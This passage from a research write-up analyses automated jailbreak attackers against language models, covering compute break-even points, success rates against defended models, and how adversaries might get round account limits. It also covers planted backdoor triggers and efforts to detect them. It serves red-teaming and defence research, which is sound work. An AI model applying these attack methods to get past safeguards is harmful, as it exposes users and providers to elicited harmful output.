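Suppose that training takes time T, an individual search takes S per target, and the attacker model takes g to write a prompt and gets k tries per target. For n targets, search takes nS and the attacker model takes T + nkg. These are equal when

n = T / (S − kg).

Search uses fewer resources below this number, and the attacker model uses fewer above it. If kg is larger than S, search always uses fewer.

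Paulus and colleagues report 972 minutes of training for target models with 7 billion parameters. Individual searches with GCG and AutoDAN took between 20.6 and 22.9 minutes on average. With a search time of 21 minutes and ten tries of two seconds each, the break-even number is

972 / (21 − 0.33) ≈ 47 targets.

The break-even calculation assumes that both methods use the same hardware and succeed equally often. The training ran on two A100 graphics cards. If each search needed only one, the methods should be compared in card-minutes. Training took 1,944 card-minutes, so the break-even number would double to about 94.

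The formula also leaves out the time to run and judge each try. If that took five seconds per try, ten tries would take 70 seconds instead of 20, and the break-even number would rise only from 47 to 49. With 100 tries, the break-even number would be 104, and with 180 tries the attacker model would never break even.

Success rates can matter more. If search solves a share s of targets and the attacker model solves a share a with its k tries, the break-even number of solved targets is

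T / (S/s − kg/a).

The next table applies this to AdvPrompter and individual GCG searches, again with 21 minutes per search and ten two-second tries. The last column gives the number of requests AdvPrompter would have to attempt to reach the break-even number.

| Target model | Solved by search | Solved by AdvPrompter | Break-even, solved targets | Requests attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99.1% | 87.5% | 47 | 53 |
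| Mistral 7B | 100% | 96.1% | 47 | 49 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.7% | 7.7% | 12 | 150 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, warm start | 23.7% | 46.1% | 11 | 24 |

The break-even number is lower on Llama 2 Chat because search fails three times out of four there, so each solved target takes a lot of search time. Without a warm start (training on suffixes found against Vicuna 13B), AdvPrompter fails even more often, but each failure takes only seconds. This helps someone who wants any dozen successes, but not someone who needs particular requests solved. The warm start would add at least two hours of search and raise the break-even number from 11 to about 12.

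The search figures come from training requests and the AdvPrompter figures from test requests. Both also count successes using a keyword rule, so the table is only a rough guide to how success rates affect the comparison between the two methods.

### Counting calls to the target model

Running time depends on hardware and programming, so it helps to count how often each method runs the target model. AdvPrompter's training search tries 48 candidates for the first token of a suffix and 4 × 48 = 192 for each of the other 29, since it extends four unfinished suffixes at once. That makes

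48 + 29 × 192 = 5,616

evaluations per suffix. With 312 training requests and ten passes over them, the total is about 17.5 million.

Lüdke and colleagues ran GCG for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or at most 256,000 evaluations per target. By this count, training AdvPrompter takes as many evaluations as 68 GCG searches, or 91 if each search stops at 192,000 candidates, as in the AmpleGCG experiments.

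The comparison with AutoDAN depends even more on whether it is measured in evaluations or time. Paulus and colleagues count 2,048 evaluations per token for AutoDAN and 48 for their own search, and call this a 40-fold reduction. But their search keeps four unfinished suffixes by default, which raises its count to 192 and makes the reduction about 11-fold. A 30-token AutoDAN suffix would take 61,440 evaluations. Training AdvPrompter would take as many evaluations as 285 such searches, but only as much time as about 43.

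The gap arises because AdvPrompter's training ran about 300 evaluations a second, while AutoDAN's search would have run about 45. AdvPrompter needs no gradients and processes several requests at once, so some of its advantage in running time comes from using the graphics cards better. A more efficient implementation of AutoDAN might reduce that advantage.

This kind of training is hardly practical through a commercial interface. Even at ten a second, 17.5 million evaluations would take about 20 days. IHO needs far fewer calls because it samples complete prompts and learns from a judge's scores. Limbach and colleagues list 15,360 training samples and six cycles for 60 behaviours. If each cycle draws that many new samples, training takes about 92,000 responses, fewer than the number of candidates in one full GCG run.

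However, each call to the target model takes much more compute in IHO than in GCG, because IHO has to generate and judge a complete response, while GCG only computes the probability of a short opening.

The same formula can be used to calculate a break-even point from the number of responses. On Qwen 2.5 7B, IHO did better with 100 samples per behaviour than any other method in the comparison did with 500. If it saves 400 responses per behaviour, the savings equal its 92,000 training responses after about 230 behaviours. The break-even number may be lower, since the other methods would have needed more than 500 samples to match IHO, if they could match it at all.

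### What published comparisons leave out

In their 2024 preprint, Paulus and colleagues describe AdvPrompter as about 800 times faster than existing methods. This is roughly the ratio of a 20-minute search to 1.5 seconds of generation, and it leaves out training. The next table includes training and allows ten two-second tries per target.

| Targets | AdvPrompter's average time per target | Speed-up over a 21-minute search |
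|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 minutes | 0.2 |
| 47 | 21 minutes | 1.0 |
| 104 | 9.7 minutes | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 minutes | 16 |
| 10,000 | 26 seconds | 49 |

Paulus and colleagues used AdvBench's test set of 104 requests, on which the speed-up is about twofold. With ten tries, the speed-up cannot exceed 63-fold, however many targets there are. A speed-up near 800-fold requires a single try. On Vicuna 7B, a single try solved 33.4 per cent of test requests, while individual GCG searches solved 99.1 per cent of training requests.

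Paulus and colleagues also attribute the 800-fold speed-up to the search inside their training loop, but their own training time rules this out. They made ten passes over 312 requests in 972 minutes, or about 19 seconds per suffix, including the updates to the attacker model. This is about 73 times faster than AutoDAN's 22.9 minutes. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they claim only that AdvPrompter writes prompts "in seconds".

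Lüdke and colleagues compare attacks by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a given success rate. They count the operations used to compute the prompts but leave out those the target model uses to respond. By this measure, Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles the text of a request, needs almost no computation. In their tests, however, both Best-of-N and their diffusion method used 2,000 responses per request.

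By a rough estimate, including the target model's response increases the computation for each try by about half, not counting judging. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. The diffusion model has roughly 1 billion active parameters and takes 64 steps. If it processes 80 tokens of prompt and response at each step, writing one prompt takes about 10 trillion operations. A target model with 8 billion parameters would need about 5 trillion to read that prompt and write 256 tokens.

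The diffusion method would still use less compute than GCG. With 80 tokens per candidate, a full GCG run takes about 330,000 trillion operations. Generating 2,000 diffusion samples takes a sixteenth of that, or about a tenth if the responses are included. Lüdke and colleagues report a larger advantage, partly because many targets need far fewer than 2,000 samples.

Their comparison also leaves out the diffusion model's pretraining on about 20 trillion tokens. This is reasonable for someone who downloads the model, since its developers have already paid for the pretraining. Other trained attackers benefit in the same way. AdvPrompter, for example, also starts from a pretrained model. However, Lüdke and colleagues found that diffusion models with less pretraining did worse on the most resistant targets and that instruction-tuned versions performed poorly. They suggest that developers release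 only instruction-tuned versions, which would leave attackers to pay for a suitable model themselves.

### Combining a trained attacker with search

The simplest way to combine the two is to try the attacker model first and run a search only if all k tries fail. If the attacker model solves a share a of the targets, those targets need no search, and the break-even number becomes T / (aS − kg). With AdvPrompter's results on Vicuna, this is 54 targets, slightly more than the 47 above, but the combination solves at least as many targets as search alone. With AdvPrompter's 7.7 per cent success rate on Llama 2 Chat, the break-even number is about 760, because most targets still need a search.

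A trained attacker can also guide the search by proposing candidates. Paulus and colleagues suggest this for both GCG and AutoDAN but tested it only with AutoDAN, where it cut the running time to about a tenth. AutoDAN normally makes about four passes over the candidates for each token, with 512 candidates per pass. With AdvPrompter proposing the candidates, it needed one or two passes and typically 48 candidates.

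The guided search saves about 20.6 minutes per target, so it makes up for AdvPrompter's training time after about 47 targets. Using AdvPrompter alone in place of AutoDAN does so after 43. Guiding the search therefore saves almost as much time and can keep the higher success rate of individual search. In Amos's terms, the guided search is semi-amortized because it still evaluates the objective for each new target.

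Adding search to a trained model doesn't always help, however. Lüdke and colleagues guided their diffusion model by generating eight candidates at each step and keeping the one that made the target model most likely to give the wanted response. With the same compute, this did no better than drawing more unguided samples. Unguided sampling already succeeded often in their tests, so there was little left to improve.

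Training can itself serve as per-instance search. IHO, by Limbach and colleagues, can train a separate attacker for a single behaviour, which takes 3,072 samples (512 in each of six cycles). Training one attacker on 60 behaviours takes half as many samples per behaviour, about 1,536, and produces a model that also works on new behaviours.

### Comparisons on an equal budget

Limbach and colleagues allow nearly every attack 512 target-model responses per behaviour. This equalizes the number of final tries, but not the work done beforehand. IHO had already used about 1,536 responses per training behaviour, while GCG had generated about 25,000 responses during its search, of which only the last 512 counted. Jailbreak-R1, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, was already trained when they obtained it, so its training did not count either.

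The equal limit also changed how PAIR worked. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly revises its attack after seeing the response, normally over three rounds in each of 30 parallel attempts. To use 512 responses, Limbach and colleagues ran 512 parallel attempts for one round each, which removed the revision.

The comparison with the untrained diffusion model is more informative because both methods get 512 responses and differ mainly in training. The table shows the percentage of 40 held-out behaviours that each version solved, according to two judges. IHO's training used StrongREJECT but not HarmBench. Latent adversarial training and continuous adversarial training are defences that fine-tune a model against disturbances to its internal states or inputs.

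| Target model | StrongREJECT, untrained | StrongREJECT, IHO | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68 | 97 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 25 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 23 | 45 | 33 | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B, continuous adversarial training | 23 | 53 | 28 | 53 |

Training the attacker raises its StrongREJECT scores on every target model. Its HarmBench scores barely change on the two undefended models, where the untrained attacker already succeeds on most behaviours, but they rise by 20 to 25 points on the two models with adversarial training. The 10-point gain against Circuit Breakers amounts to only four of the 40 behaviours tested. Training therefore seems most worthwhile against resistant targets, and anyone relying on StrongREJECT, the judge used in training, would overestimate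 its value against other models.

Limbach and colleagues also applied IHO to PAIR's attacker, an ordinary left-to-right language model, for about the same running time as the diffusion version. It completed three training cycles instead of six because it could write up to 512 tokens per attack, while the diffusion model wrote 32. Training raised its success rate on every target model except the one with Circuit Breakers, but the attacker remained less effective overall than the diffusion version.

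### When each approach is cheaper

For one target, searching for a prompt directly takes less compute than training an attacker. Sampling from a ready-made model may take even less, if the target model isn't too resistant and a few thousand queries are acceptable.

For many targets, a single shared suffix is another alternative to a trained attacker. Paulus and colleagues report that finding one took 5.6 hours with GCG and 6 hours with AutoDAN, while training AdvPrompter took 16 hours. With one try on Vicuna 7B, a shared AutoDAN suffix solved nearly twice as many test requests as AdvPrompter did. With ten tries, the two methods did about equally well, but finding ten shared suffixes would take 60 hours. Shared suffixes were of little use on Llama 2 Chat, where ten of them solved only about 2 per cent of test requests.

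If the target model changes often, the attacker model may have to recover its training cost separately for each version. At 47 targets per version, ten versions would require 470 targets. If each update cost a fifth of the original training, the average would fall to about 13 targets per version. Faster training would lower the requirement proportionally, so a 20 per cent saving, like the one Di and colleagues achieved, would reduce 47 targets to about 38.

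An attacker trained on one model can sometimes be used against another without retraining. Limbach and colleagues found that IHO attackers transferred well between models of similar robustness but poorly when robustness differed greatly. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed content filter, an attacker trained on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5 per cent of held-out behaviours, as judged by StrongREJECT, compared with 85 per cent for one trained on GLM itself. The difference is only three behaviours, but training on Qwen required no paid GLM queries. Limbach and colleagues suspect that the Qwen-trained attacker learned more easily because Qwen complied more often.

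A trained attacker makes up for its training time after fewer targets when someone wants many prompts for each one. Individual search would take 210 minutes to produce ten prompts for a target, so the break-even number would fall from 47 targets to about 5. Paulus and colleagues used 2,000 prompts to train a target model to refuse. Producing that many by individual search, at 21 minutes each, would have taken 700 hours, or 29 days. AdvPrompter would need a little over an hour to write them, or about 17 hours including its own training. Not all of these prompts would work, but if a third did, collecting 2,000 successful ones would add a little over two hours of generation, plus the time to test them.

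## What it means when a trained attacker fails

An attacker model fails on a target behaviour when the judge finds the behaviour in none of the responses to the attacker's k prompts. The target model may resist every prompt of that kind, but the attacker may also have learned too little or needed more tries, or the judge may have missed a success. Only the first explanation would reassure the target model's developer, who cannot tell from the success rate alone whether it is the right one.

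### Explanations and their tests

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, by Lüdke and colleagues, considers the set of all prompts whose responses earn an average score of at least τ from the judge for a given behaviour. If this set is empty, the hit rate α is zero for every attacker. Otherwise α depends on both the attacker and the target model.

| Explanation of the failure | Test |
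|---|---|
| No eliciting prompt exists | One success by any method refutes this, but no practical test confirms it |
| An eliciting prompt exists, but the attacker's prior makes it very improbable | Draw more samples, or run a per-instance search without the prior |
| The attacker model handles even its training cases poorly | Run a per-instance search on the training cases it failed, or train it again from a different start |
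| The attacker model does not generalize to new behaviours or a new target model | Compare it with search on both old and new cases, or retrain it on the new ones |
| The judge rejected a real success | Have people read a sample of the failed responses |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure. Researchers can also measure how often an attacker misses prompts that are known to exist by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the attacker finds it.

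The claim that no eliciting prompt exists needs a threshold and a limit on the form of the prompt. A language model gives every token some probability, so under unrestricted random sampling any response can follow any prompt at some tiny rate. A meaningful version would be that no suffix of up to 30 tokens makes the target model comply at least half the time. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10^135 suffixes of 30 tokens, which is too many to check. Even if no such suffix works, a complete rewrite of the request might still succeed.

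An inverter's failures are simpler to interpret because somebody did use a hidden prompt, so there was one to find. Either the inverter is poor or the output does not contain enough information to identify the prompt.

### AdvPrompter's results on two target models

Results from Paulus and colleagues allow several of these comparisons. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs and counted with their keyword rule. The warm-started attackers first trained on suffixes that AdvPrompter's search had found against Vicuna 13B. The last column shows individual GCG searches, which produce one suffix per request.

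| Target model | Attacker's start | Training requests, one try | Training requests, ten tries | New requests, ten tries | GCG on training requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Ordinary | 48.7 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | Warm | 59.6 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 95.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Ordinary | 8.0 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Warm | 23.4 | 48.4 | 46.1 | 23.7 |

On Vicuna's training requests, the success rate of one try from the ordinary attacker is 46.7 points lower than that of one suffix from GCG, which is the amortization gap for a single prompt. Ten tries reduce the gap to 14.3 points, so on many requests the attacker model gave working suffixes a fair probability, and more samples were enough to find one. For at least 14.3 per cent of the requests, GCG found a suffix and ten tries did not. If the keyword rule judged those cases correctly, the target model's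 robustness cannot explain the attacker's failures.

The warm start reduces the ten-try gap to 6 points. For Vicuna 13B, the warm start is extra search and training against the same target model, so more than half of the remaining gap came from training that could still be improved.

Without the warm start, AdvPrompter's ten-try success rate is 13.6 points lower on new requests than on training requests. Paulus and colleagues did not run individual searches on the new requests, so some of this drop may reflect harder requests instead of a generalization gap. The shared suffixes offer a rough control, because harder requests should lower their success rates too. With ten tries, GCG's shared suffixes lost 3.5 points and AutoDAN's lost 6.7, so at least about half of AdvPrompter's drop is probably a generalization gap. With the warm start, the drop was 14.7 points, so the warm start did not narrow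 the gap.

With ten tries on training requests against Llama 2 Chat, the ordinary attacker comes within 6.1 points of GCG, and both fail on more than three quarters of the requests. Such similar results from two quite different methods seem at first to suggest that the target model is robust and that most requests have no working suffix.

The warm-start result refutes that reading. The warm start changed the attacker model's starting weights but not the target model, the requests, the number of tries or the keyword rule, and the success rate on new requests rose from 7.7 to 46.1 per cent. Suffixes that worked on those additional requests therefore already existed, but the first attacker had failed to write them. On the training requests, the warm-started attacker also solved at least 24.7 per cent that GCG had missed.

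The first attacker failed mainly because it did not learn its own training cases, since its training loop started with almost no successful suffixes. It also generalized badly, and its ten-try success rate fell by more than half on new requests. The attacker's prior may have contributed, because the suffixes that work on Llama 2 Chat seem to be less natural text. The warm-started attacker's suffixes have an average perplexity of 159, compared with 87 for the ordinary attacker and 16 for the one trained against Vicuna 13B. Paulus and colleagues also penalized unreadable suffixes more heavily for Llama 2 Chat.

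Some of the 46.1 per cent may be false successes, because the keyword rule makes errors and Paulus and colleagues did not rescore Llama 2 with a stricter judge. But more than four fifths of the successes would have to be false to bring the figure down to 7.7 per cent. The warm-started attacker still failed on 53.9 per cent of the new requests, and these results do not show why.

### Why a flat success curve proves little

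Drawing more samples is the easiest test of whether an attacker just needed more tries. Paulus and colleagues plotted ASR@k for Vicuna 7B against the number of tries and found that it levelled off at around ten, which suggests that the attacker had by then solved everything it could.

Suppose that half of all targets have a hit rate of 0.1 and the other half have a hit rate of 0.00001. Then

ASR@k = ½(1 − 0.9^k) + ½(1 − 0.99999^k).

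The table compares this population with one in which the harder half cannot be elicited at all.

| Tries per target | Harder half at 0.00001 | Harder half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

Both curves rise to 50 per cent and stay there for a long time. In an experiment with 100 targets and 100 tries each, the harder half receives 5,000 tries, with about a 5 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The other 95 per cent of the time, the researcher has no way to tell from the results which population they sampled.

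A run of failures puts an upper limit on the hit rate. If N independent tries all fail, hit rates above about 3/N are implausible at the 95 per cent confidence level. The limit is 26 per cent after ten failures (3/N is a poor approximation for so few tries), 3 per cent after a hundred, and 0.15 per cent after 2,000, but it never reaches zero. It also applies only to the attacker that made the tries. Before its warm start, AdvPrompter had low hit rates on many Llama 2 requests that a differently trained copy could solve.

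Limbach and colleagues use a formula that draws the curve up to m tries from a single run of m. If s of the m tries on a behaviour succeeded, the expected success rate for n of them, drawn at random without repeats, is

1 − C(m − s, n) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 512 tries, 50 tries would have had a 19 per cent chance of including one. When s is zero, the formula gives zero for every n up to 512 and does not apply to larger n.

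The sampling method can also flatten the curve. Under greedy decoding, a second try adds nothing. Paulus and colleagues found that a low temperature had nearly the same effect, while a very high one produced text unlike the suffixes the attacker had learned to write. Some samplers discard improbable tokens, so a working prompt that contains one has a hit rate of zero, even though the attacker model gives the prompt some probability.

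### Searching where the attacker failed

A per-instance search can find prompts that a trained attacker would almost never produce, even with more sampling. GCG's individual suffixes for Llama 2 Chat have an average perplexity of about 97,000 under the base model AdvPrompter starts from. A 20-token suffix with that perplexity has a probability of about 10^−100, so AdvPrompter would practically never write it before training. The training penalty on unreadable text then makes it less likely to learn to write such suffixes.

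Even a weak preference for natural text can have this effect. In their main test, Li and colleagues weight the prior lightly, and the ideal attacker samples prompts in proportion to likelihood^(1/0.6) × prior^(1/6). If a gibberish prompt elicits the output 90 per cent of the time and has a prior probability of 10^−100, and a readable one elicits it 0.1 per cent of the time and has a prior of 10^−30, the ideal attacker would write the readable prompt more than five million times as often.

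When a search finds a working prompt that a trained attacker missed, scoring that prompt on the attacker's full training objective, including the penalty, helps explain the miss. If the prompt scores better than the ones the attacker wrote, training did not fully optimize the objective. If it scores worse, the attacker did what the objective rewards, and a different penalty would be more useful than more training.

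Search can also miss prompts that work. Lüdke and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened with MixAT, a defence that trains on GCG's prompts together with small changes to the model's input vectors. Of 100 harmful behaviours, GCG elicited one, PAIR one and Best-of-N two. Their untrained diffusion model, with 2,000 samples per behaviour, elicited 88. Someone who had run only GCG might have concluded that the model would resist the other 99. StrongREJECT, which scored these results, can overcount, but the diffusion model also did best with HarmBench's judge.

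In the same study, 100 prompts per behaviour from the diffusion model elicited 53 per cent of the behaviours from GPT-5 (August 2025 version, minimal reasoning). Best-of-N elicited 13 per cent, and GCG, using prompts optimised against Llama 3 8B, elicited 4 per cent. A provider that tested only with transferred GCG prompts would have thought the model far more robust than one that tried all three methods.

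### When the judge misses a success

Whether an attack counts as a failure depends partly on the researcher's threshold for success. Lüdke and colleagues count a response as harmful if its StrongREJECT score is above 0.5, while Limbach and colleagues require a score above 0.8 because lower thresholds produce more false positives.

Missed successes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge overlooks 30 per cent of real successes, independently each time, and a target counts as a failure if the judge misses them all. The chance of that is about six in a million if ten responses show the behaviour, but 30 per cent if only one does. Some misses are systematic. A rule that treats every apology as a refusal will reject every success that contains an apology, however many tries the attacker makes. Researchers who check only the recorded successes by hand will not notice such errors,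 so they need to read some of the failures too.

### Tests with planted behaviours

All the tests so far compare an attacker with other imperfect methods. A researcher can instead plant a behaviour by training a model to show it whenever the input contains a trigger, and so knows a prompt that elicits it. A hidden trigger of this kind is called a backdoor.

If training fails to plant a behaviour in the model, the attacker will be wrongly blamed for failing to elicit it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore requires that a model made for such tests reliably shows the behaviour when triggered and stays as capable as the model it came from.

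*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless trigger in Gaperon-8B, an open language model. The model's developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase in its pretraining data that makes it switch from English to French. An attacker model trained to elicit French text might succeed without finding the trigger, by writing an ordinary French sentence for Gaperon-8B to continue. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the test is about eliciting the behaviour or finding the trigger. If an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of writing each of the nine tokens correctly, it would write the whole phrase once in 10^18 tries. Training by reward would help only if part of the phrase already had some effect.

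One way to look for a trigger is to sample text from the suspect model, on the theory that the model has memorized the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Even a text about Harry Potter would not activate the backdoor without the obsessive tone.

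Per-instance searches also miss triggers that exist. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several searches on text classifiers with planted triggers. Some of the weaker methods often recovered the one-token trigger "mb" on certain combinations of model and data but not on others. They fell especially far behind the best method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Another method, PICCOLO, could not have found "mb", which was not in its list of candidate tokens.

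Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained a model to find its own trigger. They planted a one-word trigger in Llama 3.1 8B and a phrase stating the year in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, then asked each model to guess its trigger. They scored each guess by dividing the number of tokens it shared with the true trigger by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. If the trigger were "seven blue lanterns", the guess "blue lanterns" would score 2/3, counting each word as a token. For each of 100 requests, they kept the best of up to 200 guesses.

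Both models scored zero after the training that planted the backdoor. Shen and colleagues then added swapped pairs, which teach the model to write a prompt from a response, much like Li and colleagues' supervised stage. Some of these prompts contained the trigger, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Although the training data had included the trigger as a correct answer many times, the models failed to generalize to a question in a different form.

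In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model guessed a trigger, and a frozen copy responded to ten requests with the guess attached. The reward rose with the share of responses that showed the planted behaviour, and shorter guesses scored better. Shen and colleagues report that, after a period with little progress, the models began to name their triggers within a few training steps. This pattern might be expected when the reward is sparse. The frozen copy had the same backdoor throughout, so the early scores near zero reflected the guesser's training, as in AdvPrompter's first attempt on Llama 2 Chat.

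Two features made the task easier than an open-ended search. Shen and colleagues assume the defender knows what the backdoor does and only has to find the trigger. They also reward any string that produces the behaviour, even if it isn't the planted trigger.

*AuditBench* (2026) removes the first of these advantages. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 gets 16 attempts with each set of tools to work out a model's hidden behaviour. The investigator follows instructions and has no special training for the task, so its failures would not measure an amortization gap. But the models it investigates could be used to test trained attackers.

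Planted behaviours make it possible to estimate how much a failure should change someone's mind. Suppose an attacker finds 60 per cent of planted behaviours, and a developer thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have some unplanted behaviour of the same kind. If the attacker finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there falls from 50 per cent to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent.

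Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a particular behaviour. If an attacker that finds 90 per cent of such behaviours fails to find it, the chance falls to 9 per cent. But small tests leave the attacker's success rate uncertain. Finding 12 of 20 planted behaviours, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 81 per cent. The calculation also assumes that natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can check directly.

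### Training the target model on an attacker's prompts

An attacker can also fail because the target model has learned from its earlier successes. AdvPrompter almost stopped working on Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B after Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned them to refuse its prompts, but further training of the attacker restored about a third of its former success rate.

Paulus and colleagues plotted this recovery only for a single try. For Vicuna, a third of the original single-try rate is about 14 per cent. If every request had that chance of success on each try, six tries would succeed 61 per cent of the time. If the attacker always solved the same 14 per cent of requests, further tries would add nothing. The retrained attacker's six-try rate could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 61 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the unchanged attacker. Fine-tuning made the target model harder to attack,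 but testing it only with the old attacker greatly exaggerated the improvement.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) train target models on prompts from a diffusion model. They argue that earlier defences fail in part because their training prompts cover too little of natural language. A model may refuse a carefully optimized string but comply with the same request in the past tense. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts with the diffusion model, test them on the target model, and keep the 16 that elicit the most harmful responses.

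The full method, distributional adversarial training, adds a search inside the target model, known as continuous adversarial training. For each prompt, it looks for a change to the token vectors that makes the harmful response more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Another loss term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were.

The table shows the percentage of 100 other harmful behaviours that each attack elicited from Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the percentage elicited by at least one attack, including plain repetition of the request, which has no column of its own.

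| Training of the target model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the release version | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts and continuous training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The model trained only on diffusion prompts looks fairly safe against the diffusion attack, which elicits 23 per cent of the behaviours, but Best-of-N still elicits 88 per cent by scrambling the request. The model given only continuous adversarial training has the opposite weakness. Each kind of training mainly protects against attacks that resemble it. Combining the two lowers the total to 36 per cent, and to 18 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 75 per cent for MixAT on that model.

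Training protected the target model better when it used more prompts per behaviour and when those prompts were more effective attacks. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54 to 22 per cent. In a separate comparison, the model resisted the diffusion attack on 78 per cent of behaviours after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, but on only 39 per cent after training on the 16 least effective.

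The protection also made the models answer fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the full method lowered Llama 3's score from 66.0 to 46.4 per cent and Qwen's from 74.8 to 46.4 per cent.

None of the attacks in this comparison uses an attacker model retrained against the hardened target models, and the diffusion model writes its prompts without adapting to the target model at all. Limbach and colleagues' results suggest that adapting could matter. When they trained the diffusion model against a target model that had undergone continuous adversarial training, the diffusion model's success rate on held-out behaviours, as judged by StrongREJECT, more than doubled. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the full method would hold up better against such an attacker. The 36 per cent therefore counts only the behaviours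 that these particular attacks elicited, and could understate how many are reachable.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

If thousands of a trained attacker's prompts fail to elicit a behaviour, it is reasonable to argue that ordinary users will seldom encounter it by accident. A good attacker writes prompts that resemble human text and is trained to elicit the behaviour, while ordinary users are not trying to elicit it. Hu and colleagues use a similar argument to decide what to train on, preferring prompts that are likely in natural language over prompts that hardly anyone would write.

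Lüdke and colleagues prove a result that shows what this argument needs. Consider the prompts that would naturally precede the wanted response, and let s be the share of them that reliably elicit it from the target model. In the simplest case, where the target model's own distribution defines what is natural,

s ≤ α + ε.

Here ε is the total variation distance between the attacker's prompts and the natural ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of prompts. If 2,000 tries all fail, α is probably below 0.15 per cent. With ε at 5 per cent, s could still be slightly over 5 per cent, and a million more failures would not bring the upper limit on s below 5 per cent. Nobody has measured ε for these attackers. It is likely to be large for an attacker that has collapsed into a few strategies, because it assigns almost no probability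 to most natural prompts.

Real prompts provide firmer evidence about ordinary use than an attacker's failures do. If a representative sample of 3,000 user prompts never triggers the behaviour, it probably occurs in fewer than 0.1 per cent of user prompts. On a service that handles a million prompts a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 cases. Another 100,000 failures by an attacker model would make a lower rate more believable, but they would lower the 0.1 per cent limit only if someone knew how well the attacker's prompts cover what users write.

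The same failures give no comparable assurance against a deliberate attacker, who does not have to sample prompts from any particular distribution. An adversary can retrain on the current version of the target model, start from prompts that worked elsewhere, accept gibberish, or spread a request over several messages. Because the adversary needs only one prompt that works, a safety bound would have to cover every prompt they might choose.

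A measured hit rate puts a limit on the chance of success for an adversary who uses the same attacker model and gets few tries. If the hit rate α is below 0.15 per cent per attempt and the provider blocks an account after 20 attempts, the chance of success on that account is at most 3 per cent. The adversary can get around this limit by opening many accounts, or by developing the prompts on an open model first and trying only the best ones on the service.

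Limbach and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack makes a target model look more robust than it is, and they want attacks that keep improving with more computation. This suggests checking whether a failed attacker's success rate was still rising when training stopped. If it was, the remaining failures may only reflect too little training. A plateau is more informative, but the result can still depend on how the attacker starts. AdvPrompter's ordinary and warm-started attackers reached very different success rates on the same target model after the same ten passes of the main training loop.
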